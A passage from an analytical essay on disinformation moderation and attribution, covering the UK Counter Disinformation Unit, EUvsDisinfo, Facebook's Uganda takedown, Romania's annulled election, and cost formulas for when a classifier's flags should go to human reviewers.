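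Demotion looks milder than removal, so it is easier to defend as proportionate, but it often does worse on legality because users can rarely foresee it. Many never find out that it happened, so they can't challenge it. If hardly anyone can find a demoted post, a court should treat the demotion much like a removal. Demotion also resembles prior restraint if the software applies it as soon as the user uploads a post.

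Removing a post needs the strongest justification because it leaves readers nothing to judge. But if the platform tells the user which rule the post broke, the user at least knows about the decision and can contest it. Suspending an account comes closest to prior restraint of all the usual responses to a flag, because it also blocks future posts. The case for having a person decide first is therefore strongest for suspensions.

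### The argument for prior review

The argument for human review has three premises: wrongly suppressing speech is worse than failing to suppress something equally harmful, a classifier's wrong flags fall on lawful speakers, and a human reviewer would catch many of these errors. If all three are true, a person should review the flags before the institution acts, at least where a mistake would be serious.

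The first premise depends partly on who does the harm. An institution that removes a lawful post does the harm itself, whereas if it misses a lie, the liar is responsible and other people can still reply. The power to suppress posts is also dangerous because those who hold it can use it against their critics. Companies may have the opposite bias to the one this premise supports, and remove too much. Nadine Dorries, who as a minister led the UK's Online Safety Act through Parliament, now says that the threat of penalties gives companies "every incentive to err on the side of removing content", as quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners urge Burnham to review UK's "anti free speech laws"*.

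The main objection is that missed disinformation violates rights too. A voter who believes a false polling date loses her vote, just as she would if an official turned her away. A disinformation campaign may also damage its targets' reputations or put them in danger. In early 2020, false claims that 5G caused Covid-19 led people to damage mobile phone masts, and ministers worried that others would be unable to reach the emergency services. According to Garden Court North Chambers, whose barristers took part in the Covid-19 Inquiry, the inquiry found that distrust of governments and health systems left some communities more susceptible to false claims about vaccines, which contributed to significant inequalities in uptake. Other people cannot always answer a lie, particularly if it spreads just before a vote.

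So the first premise is plausible for harms of equal size, but the harms are often unequal. How much the premise matters also depends on the classifier's precision. In the earlier example of 10 million posts, the software wrongly flagged about eleven legitimate posts for each piece of disinformation it caught. Removing everything it flagged would do more harm than leaving everything up unless each catch prevented more than eleven times the harm of a wrongful removal. Someone could therefore reject the first premise and still want a person to check those flags. At 91% precision, there is about one wrongful removal for every ten correct ones, so automatic removal would do more harm than good only if a wrongful removal were more than about ten times as bad as a miss. The conclusion then depends heavily on how much worse one thinks wrongful suppression is.

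*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva et al., 2023) reports a conjoint experiment on how the public weighs the two harms. Conjoint experiments vary several features of a case at once to measure how much each affects people's decisions. The 2,564 US respondents judged posts that denied an election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination, and chose whether to remove each post and whether to penalise the account. Most preferred suppressing harmful misinformation to protecting free speech. Respondents were more willing to remove posts and suspend accounts if the consequences were severe or the user had posted misinformation before, and their choices differed significantly along political lines.

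This is evidence that the public wouldn't always put free speech first, and it supports taking severity into account. It is much weaker evidence about wrong flags, because the respondents were judging misinformation and weren't asked how many truthful posts they would sacrifice to remove it. A majority's preference also isn't enough to settle the question, since rights exist partly to protect speakers whom the majority would silence.

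The second premise is true but incomplete. Most false statements about politics or health are lawful in most democracies, which means many correct flags also fall on lawful speakers. Prior review won't help those speakers, because reviewers apply the same rule as the software. The premise also leaves out who is wrongly flagged. If the classifier was trained on troll accounts, the people it wrongly flags are probably those with strong opinions.

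The third premise is an empirical claim, and reviewers' success varies with their time, information and willingness to overrule the software. Smith points out that facts from outside a platform can decide whether a post is illegal. A moderator who sees only the post lacks those facts, as the software does. Much still went wrong at a British government unit that had people check its referrals to platforms.

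### The UK Counter Disinformation Unit

The unit began in March 2019 as a temporary team, the Counter Disinformation Cell, meant for times of heightened risk such as elections. The government activated it for the pandemic on 5 March 2020, and it later became permanent. At its peak it drew on up to 50 staff from several departments, according to a witness statement by Susannah Storey (2025), the senior civil servant responsible for it during the pandemic. From 2021 to 2023 it paid an AI company, Logically, about £1.9 million under successive contracts to monitor false narratives online.

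Big Brother Watch published its investigation, *Ministry of Truth*, in January 2023. It had made freedom-of-information requests and helped people request the personal data that the unit and its contractors held on them. One report from May 2020 recorded that the Conservative MP David Davis, who had been questioning the modelling behind the lockdown around that time, had been "highly critical of the government". Another listed a tweet linking to a petition against vaccine passports that had over 275,000 signatures on Parliament's own website. Logically marked one of Carlo's tweets, which compared vaccine passports with compulsory vaccination, as a potential breach of Twitter's rules. Carlo says Twitter's medical misinformation policy didn't mention vaccine passports and protected strong opinions.

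The government minister Paul Scully replied that the unit "does not monitor individuals", according to Civil Service World's *Government Counter Disinformation Unit ‘does not monitor individuals’, minister pledges*. Storey explains that staff searched for topics and sometimes collected names as a by-product. They could refer a post to a platform only if it appeared to break the platform's rules. A second, more experienced or more senior person checked every proposed referral, and a senior civil servant reviewed the difficult ones. The unit banned referrals of posts by elected politicians, journalists and established news outlets. Platforms gave its referrals priority but made their own decisions. Storey also describes a referral that seems to have been right. In March 2022 the unit reported a tweet in which the Russian Embassy claimed that casualties at a bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol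 were fake, and Twitter removed it.

Much of this is compatible with what Big Brother Watch found, because the safeguards that Storey describes applied mainly to referrals. The ban on referring an MP's posts didn't stop anyone from recording them in a report, and it didn't cover campaigners or academics, including Carlo. For recording, the unit relied on a general requirement in its compliance policy (published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) that each collection of data serve a legitimate policy objective and be proportionate to it. This requirement resembles the second and third parts of the human-rights test. However, staff only began combining their existing rules into this policy in autumn 2021, and they finalised it in March 2023.

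The two accounts do conflict over the Rapid Response Unit, the team that described Hartley-Brewer as a vaccine sceptic. Storey says it only shared information within government and did not deal with platforms. But emails obtained by Big Brother Watch show one of the unit's officials asking Facebook in April 2020 to remove a courier's friends-only post about his route delivering Covid tests. The month before, the government had said in a press release that the unit's work could include getting platforms to remove harmful content. The documents support Carlo's account on this point. Storey worked in a different department, which may explain the discrepancy.

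Carlo's examples can't show how often the unit was wrong, because they come from people who suspected that they were in its files, and there is no count of the entries that correctly identified disinformation. The government could have supplied one, but it refused 19 of at least 20 information requests from Big Brother Watch in full, and ministers declined to tell MPs how many posts the unit had flagged. *Module 4 Statement Evidence*, from the newsletter biologyphenom (2026), quotes a passage of Carlo's statement according to which Twitter said that 58% of the posts the unit had referred to it as rule-breaking disinformation had been wrongly flagged. The figure is third-hand, and Twitter may have read its rules more narrowly than the officials did. If it is roughly right, the unit sent Twitter more bad referrals than good ones, even after two rounds of human checking.

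The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, viewed the unit favourably in her *Module 4 Report* (2026), on vaccines and treatments. LBC quotes her findings that the unit had "clear policies governing the scope of its functions" and that, "most importantly", it did not access private data. LBC also reports that she found "nothing unlawful or inappropriate" in the unit's activities. A longer quotation, in an article by Carlo republished by Big Brother Watch, shows that her sentence was more limited. Hallett wrote that there was "in principle" nothing unlawful or inappropriate in monitoring public social media for trends in false information and flagging content to platforms.

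That is a reasonable conclusion about the activity in general, but it doesn't establish whether officials were right to record Davis's criticism or the parliamentary petition. Nor does the fact that the posts were public, because a false description of a public post can still damage its author, as Hartley-Brewer's case shows. Carlo complains that the report ignored her evidence and that the inquiry at first failed to publish it, which the inquiry called an administrative oversight. Her statement appeared in June 2026, two months after the report.

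People chose what to search for and record throughout this work, so the errors can't all be attributed to a classifier. The broader problem was that the category had grown from disinformation to include criticism that officials wanted to know about. A second reviewer applying the same category would have approved many of the same entries. The wider category may also have caused analysts to miss more disinformation. A soldier from the 77th Brigade, an army unit that helped with the monitoring, told Big Brother Watch that he had expected to look for foreign propaganda but spent his time collecting tweets from people who appeared to be British and were unhappy with the government. He said hostile foreign material received too little attention. His account is anonymous and was published by a campaign group, but it is plausible that monitoring domestic critics left analysts less time for foreign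 propaganda.

The government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. In *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, Hurfurt (2026) reports Big Brother Watch's claim, based on the group's own documents, that the unit's flags to platforms fell by 95% after the campaign began. The group also says that government flags were rising again by September 2026, the month Andy Burnham announced a new National Centre for Information Defence.

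## Diplomatic costs of a wrong or badly supported accusation

The British government could correct its file on Hartley-Brewer and apologise to her. A government that wrongly accuses another state of running an influence operation has less control over the consequences. The accused state may expel diplomats, block a website or stop cooperating on an unrelated matter, and an apology may not reverse any of this. The state may retaliate in the same ways when the accusation is true, so being right isn't always enough to justify making the accusation.

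### What an accusation can cost

Naming the wrong state harms a government that had no part in the operation, while the people who ran it carry on. The accused government can also cite the mistake whenever someone accuses it correctly. If the operation was domestic, officials may start treating citizens with an unpopular view as agents of a foreign power.

A government can also accuse the right state and still fail to persuade many others, because it can't show its evidence. Suppose its intelligence service intercepts a message in which a foreign ministry orders a disinformation campaign. Publishing the message would reveal the interception, so the government announces only its conclusion. Close allies may see the message in private and believe it. Other countries have to weigh one government's word against another's, and the accused state can safely demand proof.

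Publishing more evidence persuades more people, but it also exposes detection methods. If investigators explain that they linked forty pages through a shared advertising account, the next operation will probably use a separate account for each page.

A state can retaliate even when an accusation is correct and well supported, and it can choose a target that had nothing to do with the accusation, such as a company, a journalist or its own citizens who use a foreign service.

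A wrong accusation also makes later warnings less credible. Once an institution has had to withdraw an accusation, the next state it accuses can point to the withdrawal, and the audience has some reason to take that defense seriously.

Withholding a true accusation also does harm. The operation continues, voters don't learn who is addressing them, and other governments don't know what to look for. Officials can easily neglect this harm because staying silent doesn't prompt diplomatic complaints.

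A rough formula shows how these costs combine. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, S the harm of staying silent about a real operation, and W the harm of accusing a state wrongly, including lost credibility. Let R be the cost of retaliation and exposed methods, which the accuser pays whether or not it is right. Accusing does less harm than silence if:

p × S > (1 − p) × W + R

If S is 10, W is 20 and R is 2, p has to be above about 73%. If R rises to 10, no level of confidence justifies an accusation, because retaliation would do as much harm as silence. Nobody can measure these harms on a single scale, so nobody can use the formula to make the decision. Still, better detection mainly improves the estimate of p, while S, W and R are matters of foreign policy.

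### Resemblance and sponsorship

A classifier's score isn't a good estimate of p either, because a high score from a model like RAND Europe's means only that an account writes like known Russian trolls. The account's owner could be a paid Russian troll, an American who holds the same views, a marketing firm that copied a successful style, or another state that wants Russia blamed.

Suppose 100 networks of accounts are promoting nationalist candidates, and Russia runs 10 of them. Software trained on earlier Russian operations flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 27 of the other 90, because they use the same slogans and buy fake followers from the same sellers. Russia runs only 9 of the 36 flagged networks, so an official who assumed they were all Russian would be wrong about three quarters of them, even though the software caught 90% of the Russian networks.

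Software that sorts operations by country will also misattribute an operation run by a fourth state if engineers trained it only on Russian, Chinese and Iranian examples and it has to pick one of the three. It will pick the country whose operations are most similar. If analysts then add that result to the training data, they will train the next version on a wrong label.

To attribute a set of accounts to a state, analysts have to show that the accounts belong to one operator, that the operator works for a client, and that the client acts for the state. If they are 90% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 73% sure that all three are true.

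| Evidence | Examples | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Login addresses, devices, domain registrations | The same people or equipment ran several accounts | Operators can rent servers or route traffic through another country |
| Behavioural | Posting hours, shared scripts, choice of targets | Accounts worked together | Other groups can copy the methods, and sincere supporters may share the targets |
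| Financial | Invoices, advertising accounts, salaries | Who paid an intermediary | The payer may be a front, or may not know what the money bought |
| Intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, stolen documents | Who gave the orders | The source may be mistaken or lying, and outsiders usually can't check |

A classifier mostly contributes behavioural evidence. Other evidence is held by different organisations. Platforms have login records, banks and tax authorities have payment records, and intelligence services have intercepts. Outside researchers depend heavily on what platforms choose to publish. *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), by the election-monitoring group EPDE, describes how the group used Meta's advertising data to identify numerous unclaimed pages that had paid over €100,000 for illegal negative campaigning. The group couldn't do the same on TikTok because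 it couldn't see which posts were paid advertising.

### The EU and three Dutch publishers

In 2018 the EU withdrew accusations based largely on resemblance. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), ran EUvsDisinfo, a website that catalogued pro-Kremlin disinformation. Human volunteers looked for articles containing elements of propaganda and sent them to the EEAS for verification, according to Euromaidan Press (2018). The catalogue had about 3,800 cases in 18 languages when DW published *EU counter-disinformation efforts in disarray*.

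In December 2017, three Dutch publishers turned out to be in EUvsDisinfo's disinformation database: the newspaper De Gelderlander and the websites GeenStijl and The Post Online. De Gelderlander's article was about the missile that brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine. According to Schenk (2018), in *Dutch Parliament Approves Motion Calling To Disband EUvsDisinfo*, the listed articles quoted pro-Kremlin people and organisations or expressed critical opinions about Ukraine.

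The publishers protested, and by February the EEAS had taken GeenStijl and The Post Online off the list. All three went to court anyway. They wanted a formal rectification and, Euromaidan Press reported, €20,000 for each day their names had been on the site. On 6 March the lower house of the Dutch parliament voted to press for the closure of EUvsDisinfo. Two days later, according to European Interest, the EEAS announced that it was removing the cases and improving its internal procedures. The lawsuit then stopped. DutchNews.nl's *Cabinet to lobby Brussels to abolish ‘fake news’ watchdog* (2018) reports that the Dutch interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, at first supported EUvsDisinfo but agreed after the vote to lobby for its abolition.

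Volunteers and staff, not software, misjudged the articles, but the EEAS had also defined the category poorly. The EEAS listed material that gave a "partial, distorted or false" view and spread key pro-Kremlin messages. A newspaper with no link to Russia could meet that test by accurately quoting a Russian official, even if it made no false statement of its own.

The Dutch MPs' political objection went beyond the three articles. They held that no government body should label press publications as fake news, even when the label is correct.

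Three withdrawn cases out of 3,800 is less than 0.1%. The true error rate may have been higher, since other publishers may not have noticed or complained, but the MPs acted without waiting for anyone to measure it. The accusations harmed relations between the EU and one of its own members, rather than relations with Russia, at a time when, as DW observed, European governments were otherwise coordinating their resistance to the Kremlin.

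### Facebook and the Ugandan government

In Uganda, a company made the accusation, which seems to have been largely right. On 8 January 2021, six days before a presidential election, Facebook removed a network of accounts and pages supporting President Yoweri Museveni. Three days later it said publicly that it had linked the network to the Government Citizens Interaction Center at Uganda's Ministry of Information and Communications Technology. The people behind the network had used fake and duplicate accounts to run pages, impersonate users and make posts look more popular than they were. In a statement quoted in DFRLab's *Social media disinformation campaign targets Ugandan presidential election* (2021), Facebook said that it had moved quickly because of the election and would publish details at the beginning of February. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank,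 investigates influence operations.

Facebook and Twitter had closed almost 440 accounts close to the government. Museveni's press secretary, Don Wanyama, who had lost his own accounts, accused Facebook of trying to influence the election and blamed "foreign powers", DW reported. The government announced a ban on social media platforms and blocked Facebook.

DFRLab's later analysis, *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* (2021), supports Facebook's main finding by identifying at least five removed profiles that belonged to people associated with the ministry's centre. But the removals also covered an opposition member of parliament and journalists at pro-Museveni outlets, and DFRLab found no evidence that two public relations firms in the removed set had worked for the government to promote Museveni. Facebook also took down the pages of seven Ugandan news websites.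 A headline about "government accounts" obscures the fact that an account can belong to a network a ministry helped to run without its owner working for the ministry.

None of this establishes a software error, and Facebook didn't say whether a classifier had started the inquiry. If investigators made mistakes, they were probably at the edges of the network, where they had to decide which of the people involved had deceived anyone. Facebook's decision to act and name the ministry in the week before the vote was a political judgement. Waiting would have let officials go on impersonating users until polling day, but acting gave the government an occasion to block a service that opposition supporters also used. The government was responsible for the block, but a more accurate investigation wouldn't have prevented Ugandans from losing access.

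Facebook also planned to publish details about three weeks after accusing the ministry, so Ugandans had to vote without being able to check the claim.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been polling in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with almost 23% of the vote. He said he had spent nothing on his campaign. On 28 November the Supreme Council of National Defence, a body of senior officials chaired by the president, said there had been cyberattacks on the election and that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure by failing to mark him as a political candidate.

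The president then declassified intelligence reports. They described payments to influencers and a user who had given over €1 million on TikTok to support Georgescu, according to bne IntelliNews' *Romanian authorities reveal over €50mn funding for pro-Russian presidential candidate Georgescu*. Prosecutors opened an investigation on 5 December. The next day, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

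Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* describes the reports as alleging "a Russian-style TikTok campaign". "Russian-style" describes a resemblance but doesn't identify who ordered, ran or paid for the campaign.

Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop.ro gave a different account of part of the money, reporting that the tax authority had traced one TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a centre-right party with no apparent reason to help Georgescu. The party had hired an agency, Kensington Communication, which recruited some 130 influencers through the platform FameUp. The influencers were to describe the qualities of a good president (Kroet, 2024, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). Somebody changed the campaign's hashtag from one meaning "balance and seriousness" to one meaning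 "balance and uprightness", and Georgescu's supporters took up the new version. The videos reached 2.4 million views, and the intelligence services had cited this hashtag, according to bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*.

Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and filed a criminal complaint. It said that its brief "underwent some modifications" by people outside its team and that it did not know who had requested them, according to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*. So the PNL may have paid for a generic campaign that someone hijacked, or that viewers associated with the wrong candidate. Snoop.ro's claim about the tax authority's findings also relied on a confidential source.

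The dispute doesn't clear Georgescu or Russia, because it concerns only one of several campaigns. EDMO (2025), an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, lists $381,000 in payments through FameUp from funders that included an agency of South African origin. TikTok separately removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu and a nationalist party, AUR. According to VSquare, TikTok said the people behind the network had worked through a seller of fake engagement. Such a seller can have many clients, so identifying it doesn't identify the sponsor.

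Software could have correctly detected that 130 influencers were posting to a common script. If analysts then took the coordination as evidence of foreign sponsorship without establishing who had commissioned it, that would be a human error, better corrected by checking tax records than by analysing the posts. TikTok's alleged failure to label Georgescu as a candidate could have come from its software or its staff.

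Annulling the vote was a legal judgement with enormous political consequences. Undeclared campaign spending can break election law whether the money comes from Russia or Romania, so a court could have grounds to act without proof of a foreign sponsor. A government that publicly blames a particular state needs that proof. If a government had accused Russia of paying for the hashtag campaign, Russia could have answered convincingly by citing Snoop.ro's report, even if it had backed other parts of the effort.

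### Retaliation when no classification was wrong

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. It accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms "censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints they oppose", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*. The five were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who oversaw technology regulation; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German organisation. The State Department said that HateAid was a trusted flagger under the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to prioritise trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content.

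The department relied on a provision that excludes people whose presence could have serious adverse consequences for US foreign policy. It didn't have to show that any of the five had flagged a post wrongly. Mitchell (2025), in *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* in the conservative Daily Signal, quotes an explanation conceding that their conduct "may have been legal, and even socially acceptable" in their own countries. According to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans Over Alleged Pressure*, the department also said it could expand the list if others "do not reverse course". Breton called the ban a "witch hunt", and the European Commission condemned it and defended its right to regulate.

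Several of the five worked mainly on hate speech, so the bans weren't a response to disinformation work alone. But they make the judgements that human review depends on personally risky for reviewers. A reviewer who travels to the United States for work might hesitate to flag an American account, even with good evidence, and measures of classifier accuracy wouldn't show this.

EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, came under US pressure over a conference panel, which is even less formal than a flag. The panel, "USA as a FIMI threat: acknowledge, adapt, push back", opened the group's annual conference in Vilnius on 7 October 2026. Adevărul's *Administrația Trump ar fi făcut presiuni asupra României și altor state* summarises extracts, seen by Politico, from a State Department cable about the event. The cable objected that the conference put the United States on a level with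 Russia and China, a "false equivalence". It told American embassies to ask host governments, orally and not in writing, whether they agreed with the description. A US official said the department had asked some of the countries to reconsider taking part.

Just before the conference, somebody taped over the logos of three sponsors, the EEAS, Canada and Lithuania. The EEAS said it had asked for its logo to be removed because the organisers' presentation of some panels conflicted with the EU's official positions (Jahangir and Fleck, 2026, *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics*). Its staff still presented their research there. Canada said it had revised its participation in several panels after changes to their framing. EEAS spokesman Christian Wigand denied that the logo was withdrawn because of American pressure, but declined to say whether US officials had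 been in touch (Digi24, *UE dezminte că şi-a retras, la presiunea americanilor, sigla*).

The cable and the timing make American influence likely but don't prove it. The EEAS could also have had its own reasons for keeping its name off a panel whose title stated a conclusion. Rihards Kols, a Latvian member of the European Parliament, took a sensible middle position, reported in Mediafax's *SUA, acuzate de presiuni asupra UE pentru a opri o dezbatere*. He said he could understand an ally objecting to a description it found unfair, and that accusations of manipulation need evidence. But he also said a non-governmental conference should be able to discuss subjects allies find uncomfortable.

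The episode creates a problem for the EU's credibility. The EU defines FIMI by behaviour, so the definition should apply to any foreign state that behaves that way. If the EEAS won't put its name to a discussion of whether an ally meets the definition, Russia and China can more easily argue that the term just means influence by the EU's adversaries.

### Should politicians approve accusations?

There is a good argument that someone with political responsibility should approve an accusation, since it can lead to retaliation against people who had no part in it. Analysts may be able to estimate how likely the accusation is to be correct, but they usually don't know what else their government is negotiating with the accused state or what retaliation it could withstand. A minister can find out, and can answer to parliament if the decision goes badly.

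A minister who can stop a false accusation can also stop a true one, and critics say EU officials came close to doing so in April 2020. The EEAS was preparing a public report on coronavirus disinformation, some of it from China. Yang Xiaoguang, a Chinese diplomat, told the EU's delegation in Beijing that publication would be very bad for cooperation and would make China "very angry". Another Chinese official warned that if the EU publicly blamed China as the United States was doing, China would push back in the same way. Axios' *EU revises China coronavirus report, courting controversy* (2020) describes the diplomatic communications that contain both warnings.

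The report came out on 24 April, several days later than expected. The internal version had referred to reports of a "global disinformation campaign" by China. According to CyberScoop's *Internal EU report on coronavirus disinformation was harsher on China*, the public version was less direct and said that "other actors" were also deflecting blame. *Pressured by China, E.U. Softens Report on Covid-19 Disinformation* (Apuzzo, 2020) alleges, based on documents, emails and interviews, that officials delayed and then rewrote the report because they feared the repercussions.

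The EU denied it. Josep Borrell, its foreign policy chief, told the European Parliament that the newspaper had compared an internal report with a separate public one. The EEAS spokesman said that no outside factors had determined the timing or content. Defenders added that the EU had published even though China had asked it not to. Reinhard Bütikofer, a member of the European Parliament, said that staff had sent the text to extra editors because they expected close scrutiny and wanted to be sure they could support every statement.

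Borrell's explanation accounts for the two versions and Bütikofer's for the delay, but neither explains one of the cuts very well. The Chinese embassy in Paris had published a false claim that residents of French nursing homes had been abandoned to die. Chinese officials told the EU that the matter was settled and didn't deserve further attention, and the public report left the claim out. The claim was on the embassy's own website, so its source was clear, and a check for accuracy would probably have kept it in. An editor might still have considered it old news, so the cut doesn't prove that the EEAS gave in. DFRLab's opinion piece *The E.U. must not allow concessions to China's blackmailing* (2020) also points out that the EEAS's press department had spent days denying that any report was about to appear.

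During the row, the EEAS press office accused media outlets of "disinfo". An institution defending its own conduct has an obvious interest in using that label, which is a reason not to let its press office apply it.

The case for political approval is therefore narrower than its supporters sometimes want. Ministers have good grounds to decide whether, when and how forcefully to accuse a state, because those choices depend on the harm that retaliation or silence could do, but not to change what the analysts found or how confident they were. In the EU's case, member states received the internal report unaltered, so their governments could see what the public version had left out, while the public had to rely on a leak.

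## When a person should decide before action is taken

A government that suspects a foreign influence operation can accuse a state, stay silent, or have someone check the evidence first. A platform can likewise act on a classifier's score for a post, leave the post alone, or send it to a moderator. Checking takes time and money, so it makes sense only if it is likely to prevent a mistake that would do more harm than the delay and expense.

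Engineers first worked out when a classifier should decline to decide for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name a character, and used them to design the best recognition system. A later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting items and showed how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of what is now called the reject option. In disinformation work, the rejected items go to a person.

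### The cost rule

Let p be an item's calibrated score, or its probability of being disinformation. Let F be the harm of acting on a legitimate item, M the harm of leaving disinformation alone, and r the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers are instant and always right. The average cost per item is then:

- (1 − p) × F for acting automatically
- p × M for leaving the item alone
- r for asking a person

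Review is the cheapest of the three when

r/M < p < 1 − r/F

This range is the review band. The institution should leave an item alone below the band, and the software can act above it. If no reviewer is available, acting is expected to do less harm than leaving the item alone when p is above F/(F + M).

| Decision | F | M | r | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a post | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
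| Remove a political post | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.98 |
| Accuse a state | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 to 0.998 |

These values are illustrative. They are measured in routine reviews, each taking perhaps a few minutes of a moderator's time, so F = 50 means the platform would conduct up to 50 reviews to prevent one wrongful removal.

Labeling and removal differ only in F, which affects only the upper end of the band. At a score of 0.9, one automatic action in ten would be wrong. For labels, the average harm from these errors is 0.5 per post, which is less than the burden of a review. For removals it is 5, so a person should review the post first.

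In practice, no score justifies accusing a state automatically. A score above 0.998 would in theory, but to show with 95% confidence that at least 99.8% of such scores are right, an institution would have to check about 1,500 of them and find no errors. It is unlikely to have nearly that many confirmed attributions, and the scores usually measure resemblance to known operations. The example also leaves out retaliation, which a government may suffer even when its accusation is right, and its figure of 20 is low for an investigation that could take months. At 50, the band would begin at 0.5.

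### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers are sometimes wrong, and how often depends on the task and their working conditions. Suppose they wrongly approve action against 10% of legitimate posts and wrongly clear 10% of disinformation. The average cost of a review becomes

r + 0.1 × (1 − p) × F + 0.1 × p × M

When the action is removing a political post, the range of scores that should go to human review narrows from 0.1–0.98 to about 0.43–0.96. Most of the change is at the lower end, so many low-scored posts are better left alone than reviewed.

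In a hypothetical batch of 100 posts that score 0.2, 80 are legitimate and 20 are disinformation. Leaving them all up would result in a loss of 20 × 10, or 200. Reviewing them would result in a loss of 520: 100 for staff time, 400 for eight legitimate posts that reviewers wrongly remove, and 20 for two pieces of disinformation that they miss. With perfect reviewers, the loss would be 100.

If the reviewer calls such a post disinformation, the probability that it is disinformation rises from 20% to about 69%. Given the harms assumed for each kind of error, removal makes sense only above F/(F + M), or about 83%. The platform would therefore do better to leave the post up whatever the reviewer decides, so it has no reason to request a review.

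A second reviewer helps. Suppose the second person sees only posts that the first would remove, and the platform removes a post only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the band widens to about 0.21–0.93.

If a single reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, that reviewer should decide whether to accuse a state only when the government is between about 94% and 99.7% sure the state is responsible. A government that is 80% sure should therefore stay silent rather than leave the decision to that reviewer. It could also pay for a better investigation, which would lower the error rate.

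### Delay

A post awaiting review can do harm if it stays up, and its author loses readers if the platform hides it. The post in the earlier example receives half its views in the first six hours. If review takes six hours and the post stays up, half the harm from any disinformation happens before the decision, which adds 0.5 × p × M to the expected harm under review. If the platform hides the post instead, the added harm is 0.5 × (1 − p) × F.

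For removing a political post, with reviewers who are slow but always right, the cheapest policy is then:

| Score | Policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Leave the post alone |
| 0.2 to 0.83 | Keep it up during review |
| 0.83 to 0.96 | Hide it during review |
| Above 0.96 | Remove it automatically |

When a post scores between 0.83 and 0.96, the software hides it before anyone has looked at it. A court might treat this as prior restraint, even if it is the cheapest option.

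If review takes 24 hours, the post gets about 94% of its views before the decision. Reviewing a post that stays up can prevent at most about 0.6 units of harm, but the review costs 1 unit. Hiding the post during the review doesn't help either, because a legitimate post would lose nearly all its readers. At these costs, no classifier score justifies a review that takes a day. A slow review can still be worthwhile for an account suspension, because a mistaken suspension does harm until someone lifts it.

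### More posts than reviewers can read

If the review band contains more posts than the staff can read, they should read those for which review prevents the most harm. With perfect reviewers, these are the posts with scores at which acting and leaving the post alone would do equal expected harm. For removals that score is about 0.83, where a review prevents 7.3 units of harm after subtracting the expense of the review. For labels it is about 0.33, where a review prevents only 2.3 units. A platform that is short of staff should therefore cut reviews of labels before reviews of removals.

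Another way to handle the shortage is to set the cost of each review above the reviewer's wages, because the reviewer could have been reading something else. If the effective cost of a review rises from 1 to 5, the band for removals shrinks to 0.5–0.9 and the band for labels disappears.

Platforms faced an extreme shortage of human reviewers in March 2020, when the pandemic forced them to send moderators home. According to legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021), Facebook, Twitter and YouTube relied more on software and warned users that it would make more mistakes. They could have switched off some of the software instead and left more harmful posts up. Douek considers the decision to rely on software unusually easy, because spam and dangerous health claims would otherwise have quickly made the platforms unusable.

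A platform that never removes a post without review should use a different queue, in which reviewers start with the posts likely to do the most harm if left up. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of queue in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, though they studied hate speech rather than disinformation.

Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. None of the classifiers had both high precision and high recall at any threshold, but they ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. A simulated review queue combined this score with each tweet's engagement (likes, replies and shares) in its first ten minutes. In the simulation, three moderators read each tweet, and each read 100 tweets an hour.

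Twitter reported staffing figures in 2023 for six of the eight languages. With that staff, adjusted for the share of their work that concerned hate speech, the queue would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages. The reductions would have been meaningful in English, French and German but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The next table shows the staff needed for larger reductions in all eight languages, with costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

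| Goal | Moderators per tweet | Moderators needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, while about 11% received 80% of the engagement. Preventing engagement therefore takes less work than finding every hateful tweet, which supports giving priority to posts that are spreading quickly.

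In the simulation, reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read and act promptly. This is optimistic, since the study's own annotators agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.50). The simulation also leaves out the harm from tweets that reviewers wrongly remove. It uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure what review prevents, although that engagement has already happened by the time anyone could rank them. The 24.5% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much later engagement the reviewers could prevent.

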